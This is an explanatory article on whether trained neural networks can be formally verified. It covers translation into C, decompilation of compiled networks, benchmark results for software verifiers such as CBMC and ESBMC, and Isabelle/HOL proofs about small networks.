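# Can machine-learned software be verified? Translation into programs, extraction of formal models, and guarantees from samples

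## What does it mean to verify software that was learned?

Software verification is the branch of computer science that tries to show that a program behaves as it should on every input it may receive, including those nobody has tried. Researchers developed its methods for programs that people write in languages such as C or Java, whose instructions a tool can read line by line. A growing share of software is instead learned from examples. Engineers collect the examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit them. The result is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on those numbers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from aviation, rail and car engineers, distinguishes learned algorithms from classical ones by the fact that data, rather than instructions, determine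 what they do.

Most tools that look for security flaws process a program's instructions, and learned software has few instructions for them to process. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024), a research roadmap for the field, lists this as its first open challenge. It sketches three approaches: translate the network into an ordinary program, derive a formal model from it, or measure its behaviour statistically on a sample of inputs. To judge any of these, one needs to know what the existing tools do and require.

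### How tools analyse ordinary programs

Suppose a cash machine follows one rule. If the requested amount is no larger than the balance, the machine subtracts it; otherwise, the balance stays the same. Both numbers start between 0 and 1,000, and the bank wants to be sure the balance never falls below zero.

The most direct approach is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for failures. The most common kind of fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches, then makes small changes to the inputs that reached new parts. Fuzzing works well on very large systems. Böhme and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for open-source projects, had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in about a thousand projects. But a million test withdrawals without a negative balance don't prove that the next one won't produce one.

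Symbolic execution replaces the concrete numbers with symbols, say a for the amount and b for the balance. When it reaches the "if", it splits into two paths. On the first path, a ≤ b and the new balance is b − a. The tool uses a constraint solver to check whether any numbers satisfy both a ≤ b and b − a < 0, and none do. On the second path, the balance does not change, and the rule is safe. The method gets harder to apply as programs grow, because every further "if" can double the number of paths.

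Static analysis examines code without running it. Its most rigorous form, abstract interpretation, tracks a simplified set of values that is guaranteed to include every value that can actually occur. The simplest version stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable. In the cash machine, a and b both lie between 0 and 1,000, so this version concludes that b − a could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000 and warns of a negative balance that can never occur. A richer version also stores linear relations between variables, such as a ≤ b, which lets it prove the rule safe but needs more computation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes an analyser called Astrée that combines more than 40 such simplifications and handles aircraft programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

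In formal proof, someone writes an exact specification of what the program must do and a proof that the program meets it, and a proof assistant checks every step. This gives the strongest assurance but has required the most labour. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), the operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, and verifying it again after one later addition took around a person-year. Formal proof now takes less labour than it did. Donaldson found that the language models of late 2025 were markedly better at writing formal proofs than their predecessors, and nobody has to trust the models, because the proof assistant rejects any faulty proof.

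A *property* is a precise statement that, for every input in a given set, the output lies in a given set. A *counterexample* is an input on which the property fails. If the bank also claimed that no withdrawal ever raises the balance, and the machine accepted negative amounts, a request for −50 would be a counterexample. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts. The interval analysis above is sound but incomplete, since it could not confirm a true property. Urban and Miné explain that some such limitation is unavoidable because of Rice's theorem, a classical result on the limits of computation, which implies that no tool can decide correctness for every program. A sound tool must therefore rely on some human help, restrict the programs it accepts, or allow false alarms and runs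 that never finish.

All four techniques depend on structure that a programmer put into the code. A fuzzer needs distinct regions of code to distinguish new kinds of input from old ones, and symbolic execution needs few enough branches to follow. Static analysers rely on simplifications chosen to suit the way people write programs. A person writing a proof has to know why each loop works.

### What a trained network contains

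A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear step. The most common is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights, and in the systems considered here they stay fixed afterward.

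A network does have code that a tool can read, but it is a short routine that repeats the same arithmetic for each layer. Two networks of the same shape share this code even if one steers an aircraft and the other reads postcodes, because they differ only in their weights. A fuzzer that records which lines have run provides almost no information, because nearly every input runs all of them. Each ReLU does act as a branch, with one outcome for positive sums and another for negative ones, but a network may have many thousands of ReLUs, and none corresponds to a decision that a person made and could explain.

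Brucker and Stell (2025), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, observe that the tools for certifying high-assurance systems assume human-readable code, which a trained network lacks. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how many of the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, would remain usable without it. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a full specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods did. These figures depend on their judgement of which methods apply, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if a good many of the individual judgements were changed.

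The weights define an exact function even though they are unreadable, and one can prove things about that function without understanding why it has the form it has.

### An example small enough to follow by hand

One very small network will serve as a test case throughout. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and has two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

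y = h1 + h2

For x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, the first neuron gives 0.5, the second gives ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and y is 0.5. Swapping the inputs swaps the neurons' outputs, so y is still 0.5. The network computes the distance between its inputs, |x1 − x2|. A programmer would have written this in one line, but the network encodes it in six weights, each 1 or −1, with no explicit reference to distance.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a property for a network f as "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. In both properties below, P is the condition that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1.

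- **Property A:** y ≤ 1. This is true.
- **Property B:** y ≤ 0.99. This is false, but only on one ten-thousandth of the square of possible inputs.

Property A tests whether a method can establish something true about infinitely many inputs, and Property B tests whether it detects a rare failure. A tester who checked only a thousand inputs, picked uniformly at random from the square, would probably find that they all satisfy Property B and miss the failure.

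### Three routes from the 2024 roadmap

Böhme and colleagues call the first route *transpilation*, the automatic translation of a network into source code in an ordinary programming language. They require the resulting program to show "all and only those behaviors" of the original, and existing verification or static-analysis tools must be able to analyse it. If the program omits or adds behaviors, verification results for it may be wrong for the network. A translation that cut every output above 0.98 down to 0.98 would satisfy Property B, which the network violates, so a proof of that property for the program would not apply to the network. A translation that occasionally returned 1.2 would violate Property A, which the network satisfies, and engineers would look for a fault the network does not have.

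The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Writing out the three lines of the example in C takes a minute, and the result is faithful apart from rounding. Doing the same for a large network produces a very long program with as little human-designed structure as the weights had. The roadmap leaves open whether a tool that accepts such a program can also reach a verdict on it. Its only citation for transpilation is a 2020 paper by Haoze Wu and colleagues, *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*. Judging by its title, the paper is about running checks on networks in parallel, and translation into ordinary code is at most a side issue. So in 2024 this route was more a proposal than an established technique.

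The second route would use new analysis techniques to extract a formal model of computation directly from the network, without an intermediate program. The model would represent all of the network's executions, and engineers would reason about it. A simple example is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The roadmap does not specify which kinds of model would suit which kinds of network. The requirement to cover *all* executions is as strict as the one on transpilation, and for the same reason, because a proof about a model that omits a behaviour can miss a failure.

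The third route gives up certainty about every input and instead bounds how often the network fails. Engineers sample inputs from the *operational distribution*, the probabilities with which inputs occur when the system is in use. They observe how often the network fails on the sample and calculate how large the true failure rate could still be. A typical result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the sampled distribution is at most ε. This route only requires running the network, so it works however large or unreadable the network is. But the guarantee is weaker. For example, if inputs in use are drawn evenly from the square, a guarantee with ε = 0.001 for Property B would be correct even though Property B is false.

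Specialised network verifiers offer a more direct option, which the roadmap does not list separately. They prove properties directly on the weights, without translating the network first.

### Where does the property come from?

Unlike most interesting requirements, properties A and B can be written down. The same is true of the requirements for some real systems, such as ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its network version takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and returns one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the software formulated nine properties for it. Property 3, as Cordeiro and colleagues summarise it, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This translates into a range for each of the five measurements and a condition on the output.

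The inputs to a pedestrian detector are pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true of images showing a pedestrian and false of all others. Delseny and colleagues tried starting from the dictionary, which defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot. That leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and each definition uses another word that needs defining. They point out that any non-mathematical definition has this problem. It is most serious where machine learning is most useful, in tasks where the concept is far removed from the raw data.

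Their answer was to treat the training data as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness and completeness. Salay and Czarnecki had already rejected the idea that a training set could replace a specification. A specification is valuable because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite, may not be representative, and tends to contain few of the rare situations in which people get hurt. Salay and Czarnecki seem to be right about proof. A million labelled photographs give a verifier no statement to prove about the next photograph, though they can support a different kind of claim, an estimate of the error rate.

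Researchers have mostly responded by checking a different property that they can write down, usually *local robustness*, which means that no change below a set size to a given input changes the network's decision. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) argues that the field remains centred on this property because fuller specifications are often impractical or impossible. Donaldson's group used a similar idea to test compilers for graphics programs, whose language leaves rounding so loose that no single output image is the correct one. They altered each program in ways that should not affect the picture and compared the pictures before and after. A large difference exposed a compiler bug, and the method found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver they tried. Local robustness likewise avoids the need for a definition of "pedestrian", but it demands much less than correctness, since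 a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust.

Another approach is to specify the behaviour of the whole system without writing a separate specification for its perception component. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing systems such as self-driving cars, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and checks the complete system in simulation. A property such as "the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian" can be checked there because the simulator has the pedestrian's coordinates. The conclusion then depends on how closely the simulation resembles real streets.

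The gap is wider for language models. "The answer is harmless" has no agreed formula, and the set of possible questions has no clear boundary. Constitutional AI, a training method that steers a model with a list of written principles, comes closest to a stated requirement. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that these principles have no formal meaning, so two of them may conflict, and a model's compliance with any one of them can't be proved or disproved. The survey also found no system that turns ambiguous requirements in ordinary language into verified formal ones across open-ended tasks. The software that runs a language model is easier to specify because, as Donaldson points out, the next-token computation is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. But a proof that the software computes this function exactly would not show whether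 the answers do harm.

Conventional programs have this problem too. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that verification pipelines check a program against its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. A proof assistant will accept a valid proof even if the statement proved is not the one people intended. With a network, the problem starts earlier, because many tasks have no candidate specification at all.

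Neither translation into C nor an extracted model supplies the missing formula, so both let us prove only properties that someone has stated formally. Sampling does not need the formula, because a person can judge whether the network was right about each sampled image without defining a pedestrian. The result is a bound on how often the network's answers differ from that person's.

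## Can a trained network be translated into an ordinary program?

Engineers routinely translate trained networks into C, though seldom to verify them. Microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside appliances and sensors, often have little memory and no operating system, so they can't run the large software libraries used to train networks. Exporters avoid this problem by converting the trained network into C source code. For example, onnx2c converts networks stored in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common file format, and keras2c converts networks built with the Keras library.

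An exporter can translate a trained network into a program mechanically. It writes the weights as constant arrays and turns each layer into loops that multiply and add. ReLU becomes a comparison with zero. According to the project description on ecosyste.ms, onnx2c generates a single C file, fixes the size of every buffer before the program runs, and needs no library beyond the standard C maths functions. The company emmtrix offers a similar exporter and lists safety-critical firmware among the exporter's uses.

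In this style, the network that computes |x1 − x2| looks like this:

```c
static const float W[2][2] = {{1, -1}, {-1, 1}};
static const float V[2] = {1, 1};

float network(const float x[2]) {
    float y = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float s = 0;
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
            s += W[i][j] * x[j];
        float h = (s > 0) ? s : 0;   /* ReLU */
        y += V[i] * h;
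    }
    return y;
}
```

W contains the four weights of the hidden neurons, and V contains the two weights of the output. Property A becomes an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The test program lets x take any values between 0 and 1 and then runs `assert(network(x) <= 1)`. Proving the property means proving that this assertion never fails, which is a standard task for a software verifier. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested existing verifiers on 912 C programs they built with such assertions, ranging from single non-linear functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

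### Code with almost nothing to read

The one-line version of the example is `return fabsf(x[0] - x[1]);`, where `fabsf` takes the absolute value. What the exported version computes depends on its weights. If we change the second entry of W from −1 to 1, every executable line stays the same, but the first neuron adds the inputs instead of subtracting them, and the network no longer computes a distance.

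As a network grows, its weights increasingly outnumber the instructions in its code. In *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compiled VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, into machine code. With one compiler, the result had on average 5,729 instructions in 33 functions, or roughly 24,000 parameters per instruction. The functions that carry out the network's computation correspond to mathematical operations such as convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and no function corresponds to a concept such as "wheel" or "face".

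In some ways, such code is easier to analyse than ordinary software. As Wu, Kim and colleagues observed in *DnD* (2022), it consists mostly of nested loops, with no jumps to addresses computed at run time and no calls to the operating system, so a tool can reliably reconstruct the order of operations. But that order is nearly the same for every input, so knowing it does little to explain why one image gets a different label from another.

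### How many paths are there?

The exception is the comparison inside each ReLU, which can go either way. A path through the program is one complete sequence of outcomes, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ paths. The example has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations to consider:

| Sum in neuron 1 | Sum in neuron 2 | Inputs that take this path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | none | – |
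| positive | zero or negative | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | x1 = x2 | 0 |

The first combination is impossible because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. On each of the other three paths, the network reduces to a simple formula, so symbolic execution easily settles both properties. For Property A, the solver searches for inputs between 0 and 1 with x1 > x2 and x1 − x2 > 1, and finds none. It rules out the other two paths just as quickly. For Property B, it searches for inputs with x1 − x2 > 0.99 and can return x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample.

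A network with 300 ReLUs is very small, but it has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A tool that checked a billion per second would need more than 10⁶³ times the age of the universe to finish.

This is an upper limit, and the true number can be far lower. Suppose all 300 ReLUs sit in one layer and the network has only two inputs. Each ReLU then switches between its two outcomes along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Three hundred lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 300 + (300 × 299)/2 = 45,151 regions, and a tool could check them all. With more inputs, the number of paths can reach the upper limit. Suppose the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and each of the 300 ReLUs receives the brightness of a different pixel minus 0.5. Each combination of bright and dark among those 300 pixels then takes a different path, so all 2³⁰⁰ paths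 are possible.

Rewriting the code does not remove the difficulty. An exporter could express ReLU as `fmaxf(s, 0)`, a call to a maximum function with no visible branch. Symbolic execution would then follow a single path and produce one formula with 300 maximum operations, and the solver would have to work through the cases instead. A good solver can rule out many cases with one argument, so it rarely has to visit all of them. But Manino and colleagues note that the worst-case difficulty depends on the number of non-linear steps in the network, and that number is the same in both versions.

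### Why code coverage says little

Testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. In an ordinary program, a line that no test has run is an obvious place to look for undiscovered faults. In the C version of the example, the single input (0.7, 0.2) runs every line. It also produces both outcomes of the ReLU comparison, because the first neuron's sum is positive and the second's is negative. This one test therefore gives 100% line and branch coverage without revealing Property B's failures.

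If an exporter wrote a separate comparison for each neuron, the test would cover only half of the branches. Adding the input (0.2, 0.7) would restore 100% coverage but still not find a failure. For 300 ReLUs, full branch coverage means observing 600 outcomes, which a handful of inputs might achieve, but there can be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes.

Security researchers have found the same thing in real networks. Liu and colleagues report that one meaningless input in the right format is enough to reach 100% coverage of a compiled network. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that any valid input covers the whole model. This was useful to both groups because they wanted to recover a network from its machine code and needed to run each operation only once.

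### Recovering a network from machine code

Manufacturers often ship a network as a compiled binary, a file of machine instructions, without the original ONNX file. An attacker may want to steal the network, and an owner who has lost the original may want to inspect or repair it. Both need a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into a more readable form. Compiled networks make heavy use of instructions that process several numbers at once. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary decompilers, which produce something like C, translate these instructions poorly, giving code full of long loops and operations on individual bits.

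Their own tool, DnD, recovers the network's layers instead. It first locates the functions that contain nested loops or call mathematical functions, since these are likely to implement the layers. It then executes each function symbolically, with the loop counters as symbols. To keep the number of paths manageable, it runs only one iteration of each loop, which is enough because every iteration performs the same calculation on different numbers. This yields a formula for the layer's output, which DnD compares with a library of formulas for known operations. It then uses the layers' memory addresses to work out which layer feeds which, reads the weights from memory, and writes the network to an ONNX file.

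In the C example, this procedure would find that each sum adds products of the form W[i][j] × x[j], with two loop counters, and that a ReLU follows. Two counters indicate a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input. A convolution has the same kind of formula but needs at least four counters.

Wu and colleagues tested DnD on 15 binaries made from three image classifiers, using two compilers and three types of processor. All 15 recovered networks had the same structure as the originals and gave the same labels on all 10,000 test images. DnD supported all the operations in 30 of 37 widely used networks. It could not handle sorting, searching or recurrent structures, in which a network feeds its own output back in.

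BTD, Liu and colleagues' decompiler, relies more on observing the binary as it runs. It uses a small neural network to predict from the instructions which operation each function performs. It then runs the binary on one valid input and records which function's output becomes another's input. BTD symbolically executes the recorded instructions to get the formula for each layer, and uses the formula to work out the layer's dimensions and where its weights are stored. It recovered correct networks from 59 of 65 binaries. When Liu and colleagues recompiled the recovered networks, nearly all matched the originals on the test inputs.

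Part of BTD's accuracy may have come from overlap between its training and test data. Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of the training data for one compiler and 18.3% for the other also appeared in the test set. After they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it identified between 55% and 80% of operations correctly on average, depending on the compiler version, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported at least 98%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but the overlap is a serious flaw in the original test. The flaw affects only the step that guesses the operations. Once Li and colleagues corrected the wrong guesses, BTD's recovered networks matched the binaries.

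Their tool, NeuroDeX, uses a language model for that step and recovered nearly identical networks from 88 binaries, after some corrections. It did less well on eight binaries that stored their weights as low-precision integers to save space, where the recovered networks chose the same label as the binary 72% of the time on average.

These are considerable achievements in reverse engineering, but even a perfect decompiler would return only the architecture and weights that the original engineers already had. For the example network, it would return six weights and two ReLUs, and someone would still have to work out that together they compute a distance. For VGG16, it would return 138 million numbers to interpret.

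An attacker can use those numbers without understanding them. Wu and colleagues recovered an image classifier from a commercial microcontroller and used its weights to calculate how small changes to each pixel would affect the output. They then altered test images in the most damaging direction, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 11.4%. An attack without access to the weights, using changes of the same maximum size, reduced accuracy only to 57.3%.

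### What translation does deliver

An ONNX file describes a network's mathematics, but Manino and colleagues point out that it contains too few implementation details to verify the software itself. A C file does specify the order of additions, the type of each number and the layout of memory. The order matters because computers round after each step, so two versions of the same network that add numbers in different orders can give slightly different answers.

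A C file also lets tools check properties that don't depend on the network's task, so no one has to define a concept such as "pedestrian" first. One such property is the absence of reads or writes outside the program's arrays, which are a common source of security flaws. In code like the example, the loop limits are constants, so a tool can check this without considering the weights.

If the device runs the C file itself, a proof about that file applies to the deployed code even if the exporter made a mistake, provided the C compiler translates the file correctly. Such a mistake could still make the device behave differently from the network the engineers trained. The proof depends on the C code matching the network only if engineers verify the C version and deploy another. Exporters generally test for this match but do not prove it. The emmtrix tool, for instance, runs the generated code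 and compares its outputs with those of a reference program, allowing for small rounding differences.

The other benefit is that a single analysis can cover learned and hand-written code together. Many devices run a network through a general-purpose engine, which reads a description of the network from a file and calls the matching operations in turn. emmtrix, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that such engines hide the control flow and limit static analysis. An analyser would indeed have to work through the engine as well as the network, whereas in exported code the network is one more function in the program.

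Suppose a programmer adds a line after the call to `network` that replaces any output above 0.99 with 0.99. The complete program now satisfies Property B, although the network inside it does not. Even simple interval analysis can prove that the program satisfies it. The analysis calculates that the network's output lies between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove Property A, but the added line lowers the upper limit to 0.99.

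A combined analysis can also find mistakes in the code that prepares the inputs. Both properties assume inputs between 0 and 1. If the network takes inputs in metres and the calling code supplies centimetres, the network will receive 70 instead of 0.7, and a proof of Property A no longer applies. A verifier that examined only the network would miss this error because it is in the calling code.

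## Can existing software verifiers check the translated code?

Translating a network into C helps with verification only if a software verifier can reach a correct verdict on the result. Manino and colleagues measured how often verifiers do so on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their benchmark of 912 C programs. The programs compute single functions, single small layers, or complete networks, so the difficulty rises in steps.

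### A benchmark with known answers

To grade the tools, Manino and colleagues needed to know the correct verdict for every program in advance. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462, so a tool can't score well by always giving the same answer.

For functions of one number, they tried every possible input, since a 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values. They built many of the larger programs around a known answer. For example, they turned logical puzzles into networks. The condition "p or q" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − p − q), which gives 0 if p or q is 1, and 1 if both are 0. With one such neuron per condition, the network can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. They wrote each puzzle around a solution or derived it from a contradiction, so they knew the correct verdict. The largest of these puzzle networks has about 170,000 parameters.

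Another 331 programs came from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Where the property was false, Manino and colleagues ran the known counterexamples through the C code and dropped two tasks in which the failure no longer occurred. For the 125 true properties, they had to rely on the results of the network verifiers, which assume exact arithmetic. The C code rounds its numbers, so a few of those properties could be false for it.

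### What the eight tools achieved

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

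| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

A false proof is more dangerous than a false alarm because it can let a real fault through. All ten of PeSCo's false proofs concerned puzzle networks. A false alarm mostly wastes time, and engineers can often expose one by running the program on the reported counterexample. Pinaka prints no counterexample, but CBMC prints the full one, so CBMC could still help find faults even though more than a quarter of the failures it reported were not real.

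ESBMC was the most successful of the tools that made no mistakes. Everyone who wrote the benchmark also helps develop ESBMC, though they say they left it unchanged for this study. Its developers had also seen an earlier edition of the benchmark, with about two-thirds of the programs, before they submitted the 2024 version. This makes its lack of mistakes weaker evidence of how well it would check unfamiliar code.

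The tools' success rate fell quickly as the programs grew. The average tool solved 42% of the single-layer programs and 6% to 10% of the complete networks that Manino and colleagues built, depending on the type. The networks from VNN-COMP have only 64 to 512 neurons, yet the average tool solved 3% of the control tasks and none of the tasks about estimating probabilities. CBMC was the only tool that solved any of the control tasks.

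ESBMC's results show the size limit more precisely. It solved every puzzle with five variables, whose networks have 122 to 322 parameters according to the paper's formula for network size. It also solved four puzzles with eight variables, whose networks have at most 706 parameters, but no larger puzzles. In another group of networks, it proved properties only when the layers were four neurons wide. It found counterexamples for some wider networks, which is easier because a single failing input disproves a property. VGG16, the image classifier from the decompilation experiments, has more than 190,000 times as many parameters as any puzzle network that ESBMC solved.

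### Why the tools struggle

CBMC and ESBMC use bounded model checking. They unroll every loop into a straight sequence of operations, translate the sequence into one large logical formula, and pass it to a solver, which looks for input values that make the assertion fail. In the C program for |x1 − x2|, the loops unroll into six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, few enough for the solver to handle easily.

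The formula has to reproduce the computer's arithmetic bit by bit. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. To multiply two such numbers, the computer multiplies each digit of one by each digit of the other, which gives 576 single-bit products. It then adds these products, and shifts and rounds the result. Knowing one factor in advance simplifies this, and a weight of 1 or −1 makes it trivial, but trained weights rarely have those values. A network with 170,000 weights needs close to 100 million single-bit products before any simplification. On networks with more than about 6,000 parameters, ESBMC's memory use dropped sharply. Manino and colleagues think that it ran out of time while still building the formula, before the solver had started.

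A general-purpose verifier also does not use the code's layered structure. In exact arithmetic, the sum inside a neuron is linear, and a network verifier can compute bounds for a whole layer at once. Rounding after every step makes the sum nonlinear, and a software verifier treats the layer as a long list of separate operations.

Maths functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which many networks use in place of ReLU, cause a different problem. The C99 standard leaves their accuracy to whoever writes the library, so a verifier can't determine their exact return values from the program alone. 2LS rejects programs that call them. CBMC allows most of them to return any number, sometimes within a sensible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. If the property to check is that tanh never falls as its input grows, a tool that works this way can set tanh(1) to 0.9 and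 tanh(2) to 0.1, and report a failure that no reasonable library would produce.

Such an alarm is little help to an engineer who knows which library the device uses, even if it could be defended because the C standard doesn't rule out a bad library. CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on puzzle networks, which call no maths functions, so a bad library can't explain them. When Manino and colleagues ran CBMC's counterexamples for such programs, the property held.

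They then added C code for the maths functions to each program, taken from two existing libraries. With one library, MUSL, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while their correct verdicts barely changed. But PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer reached a verdict on any program. Across all eight tools, correct verdicts fell from 793 to 716. Manino and colleagues conclude that the added code brought no visible improvement. That is fair when judging how many programs the tools can solve, but the code removed most of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts.

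### Have the tools improved?

The first edition of *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) had 607 properties. Manino and colleagues ran six leading verifiers on it, and all six gave many wrong verdicts relative to the number of correct ones. The programs then became part of SV-COMP 2024, whose rules let developers see the tasks and repair their tools before the competition. Manino and colleagues report that wrong verdicts fell dramatically, and that tool developers said informally that many of the repairs were a direct response to the benchmark. The developers also found mistakes in the benchmark, including two properties with the inequality reversed.

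Manino and colleagues also ran every competition version of ESBMC since 2018 on the 912 programs of the current edition:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops, which made the tool declare most programs safe. About half of the programs were safe, so the number of correct verdicts rose as well. Nobody noticed the bug until the first edition of the benchmark appeared. Since the repair, ESBMC has made few mistakes, but the 2026 version solved only half as many programs as the 2025 version and ran out of time on all the others.

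The current edition joined SV-COMP in 2026. Manino and colleagues found that some verifiers improved, though less than after the first edition. One reason may be that fewer people were available to make repairs. The official results page, SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), lists 2LS, CBMC, DIVINE, PeSCo and Pinaka as inactive, meaning that no team currently supports them.

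SV-COMP has no separate category for networks. The nearest is its floating-point category of 1,400 tasks, where tools earn points for correct verdicts and lose points for wrong ones. A variant of ESBMC scored highest, with 1,009 of a possible 2,371 points, while CBMC scored −785 and Pinaka −351. These scores cover all kinds of floating-point programs, so they are weak evidence about networks in particular. They suggest that wrong verdicts on floating-point arithmetic are still a problem beyond networks.

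In many of the competition's categories, a verifier that claims a proof must also supply a correctness witness, a record that lets a second tool check the claim. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the competition did not support these witnesses in the floating-point category, so proofs claimed there were not independently checked in this way.

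### Proving properties in Isabelle/HOL

A proof assistant avoids this weakness because it checks every step of a proof. Brucker and Stell built a way to import neural networks into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A single command reads a network trained with the TensorFlow library, turns it into formal definitions, and automatically proves that the result meets the basic requirements of their theory, which covers networks without feedback loops.

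Their main example looks at an image of four grey pixels and decides whether it contains a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has 16 hidden neurons and 131 parameters. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Brucker and Stell proved that the whole network reduces to a short formula. From pixel values between 0 (white) and 1 (black), it computes

y = 2(x3 + 2·x2 + 4·x1 + 8·x0)

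and compares y with eight fixed thresholds to choose the label. They then proved that every possible image gets exactly one of the three labels.

The formula also makes robustness easy to follow. Suppose x3 and x2 are nearly black, between 0.96 and 1, and x1 and x0 are nearly white, between 0 and 0.04. Then y lies between 5.76 and 6.96. The nearest thresholds are 5 and 7, so all these images get the same label, as Brucker and Stell proved. If x3 and x2 are fully black and x1 and x0 darken to 0.05, y becomes 7.2 and the label changes.

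Their second example is a network with 46 parameters that recognises four patterns of nine pixels, and they proved that it labels each pattern correctly. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) had earlier applied the approach to a network that classifies digits.

Building the theory took a lot of work, although importing a network with it takes little. The published document runs to more than 110 pages even without the proofs. Much of the theory is general, so the next network should need less work. Someone still has to find a suitable argument for each new property, although language models that write formal proofs may take over some of that. Both examples are also smaller than the largest networks on which ESBMC succeeded.

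The theorems describe the network in exact arithmetic. Brucker and Stell connected them to the trained network by comparing its outputs with those of the Isabelle version on test data, and for the line classifier the outputs agreed to within a millionth. The proofs are more trustworthy than a software verifier's verdict, but they apply to an idealised network, whereas a correct verdict from CBMC or ESBMC covers the rounding in the C code.

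### Borrowing from network verifiers

Manino and colleagues propose two changes to software verifiers. The first is built-in support for maths functions, which should reduce false alarms but, judging by the experiment with MUSL, won't make large networks manageable. The second is to add procedures for network code, adapted from the algorithms that network verifiers use. These algorithms calculate linear bounds on each layer's outputs and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

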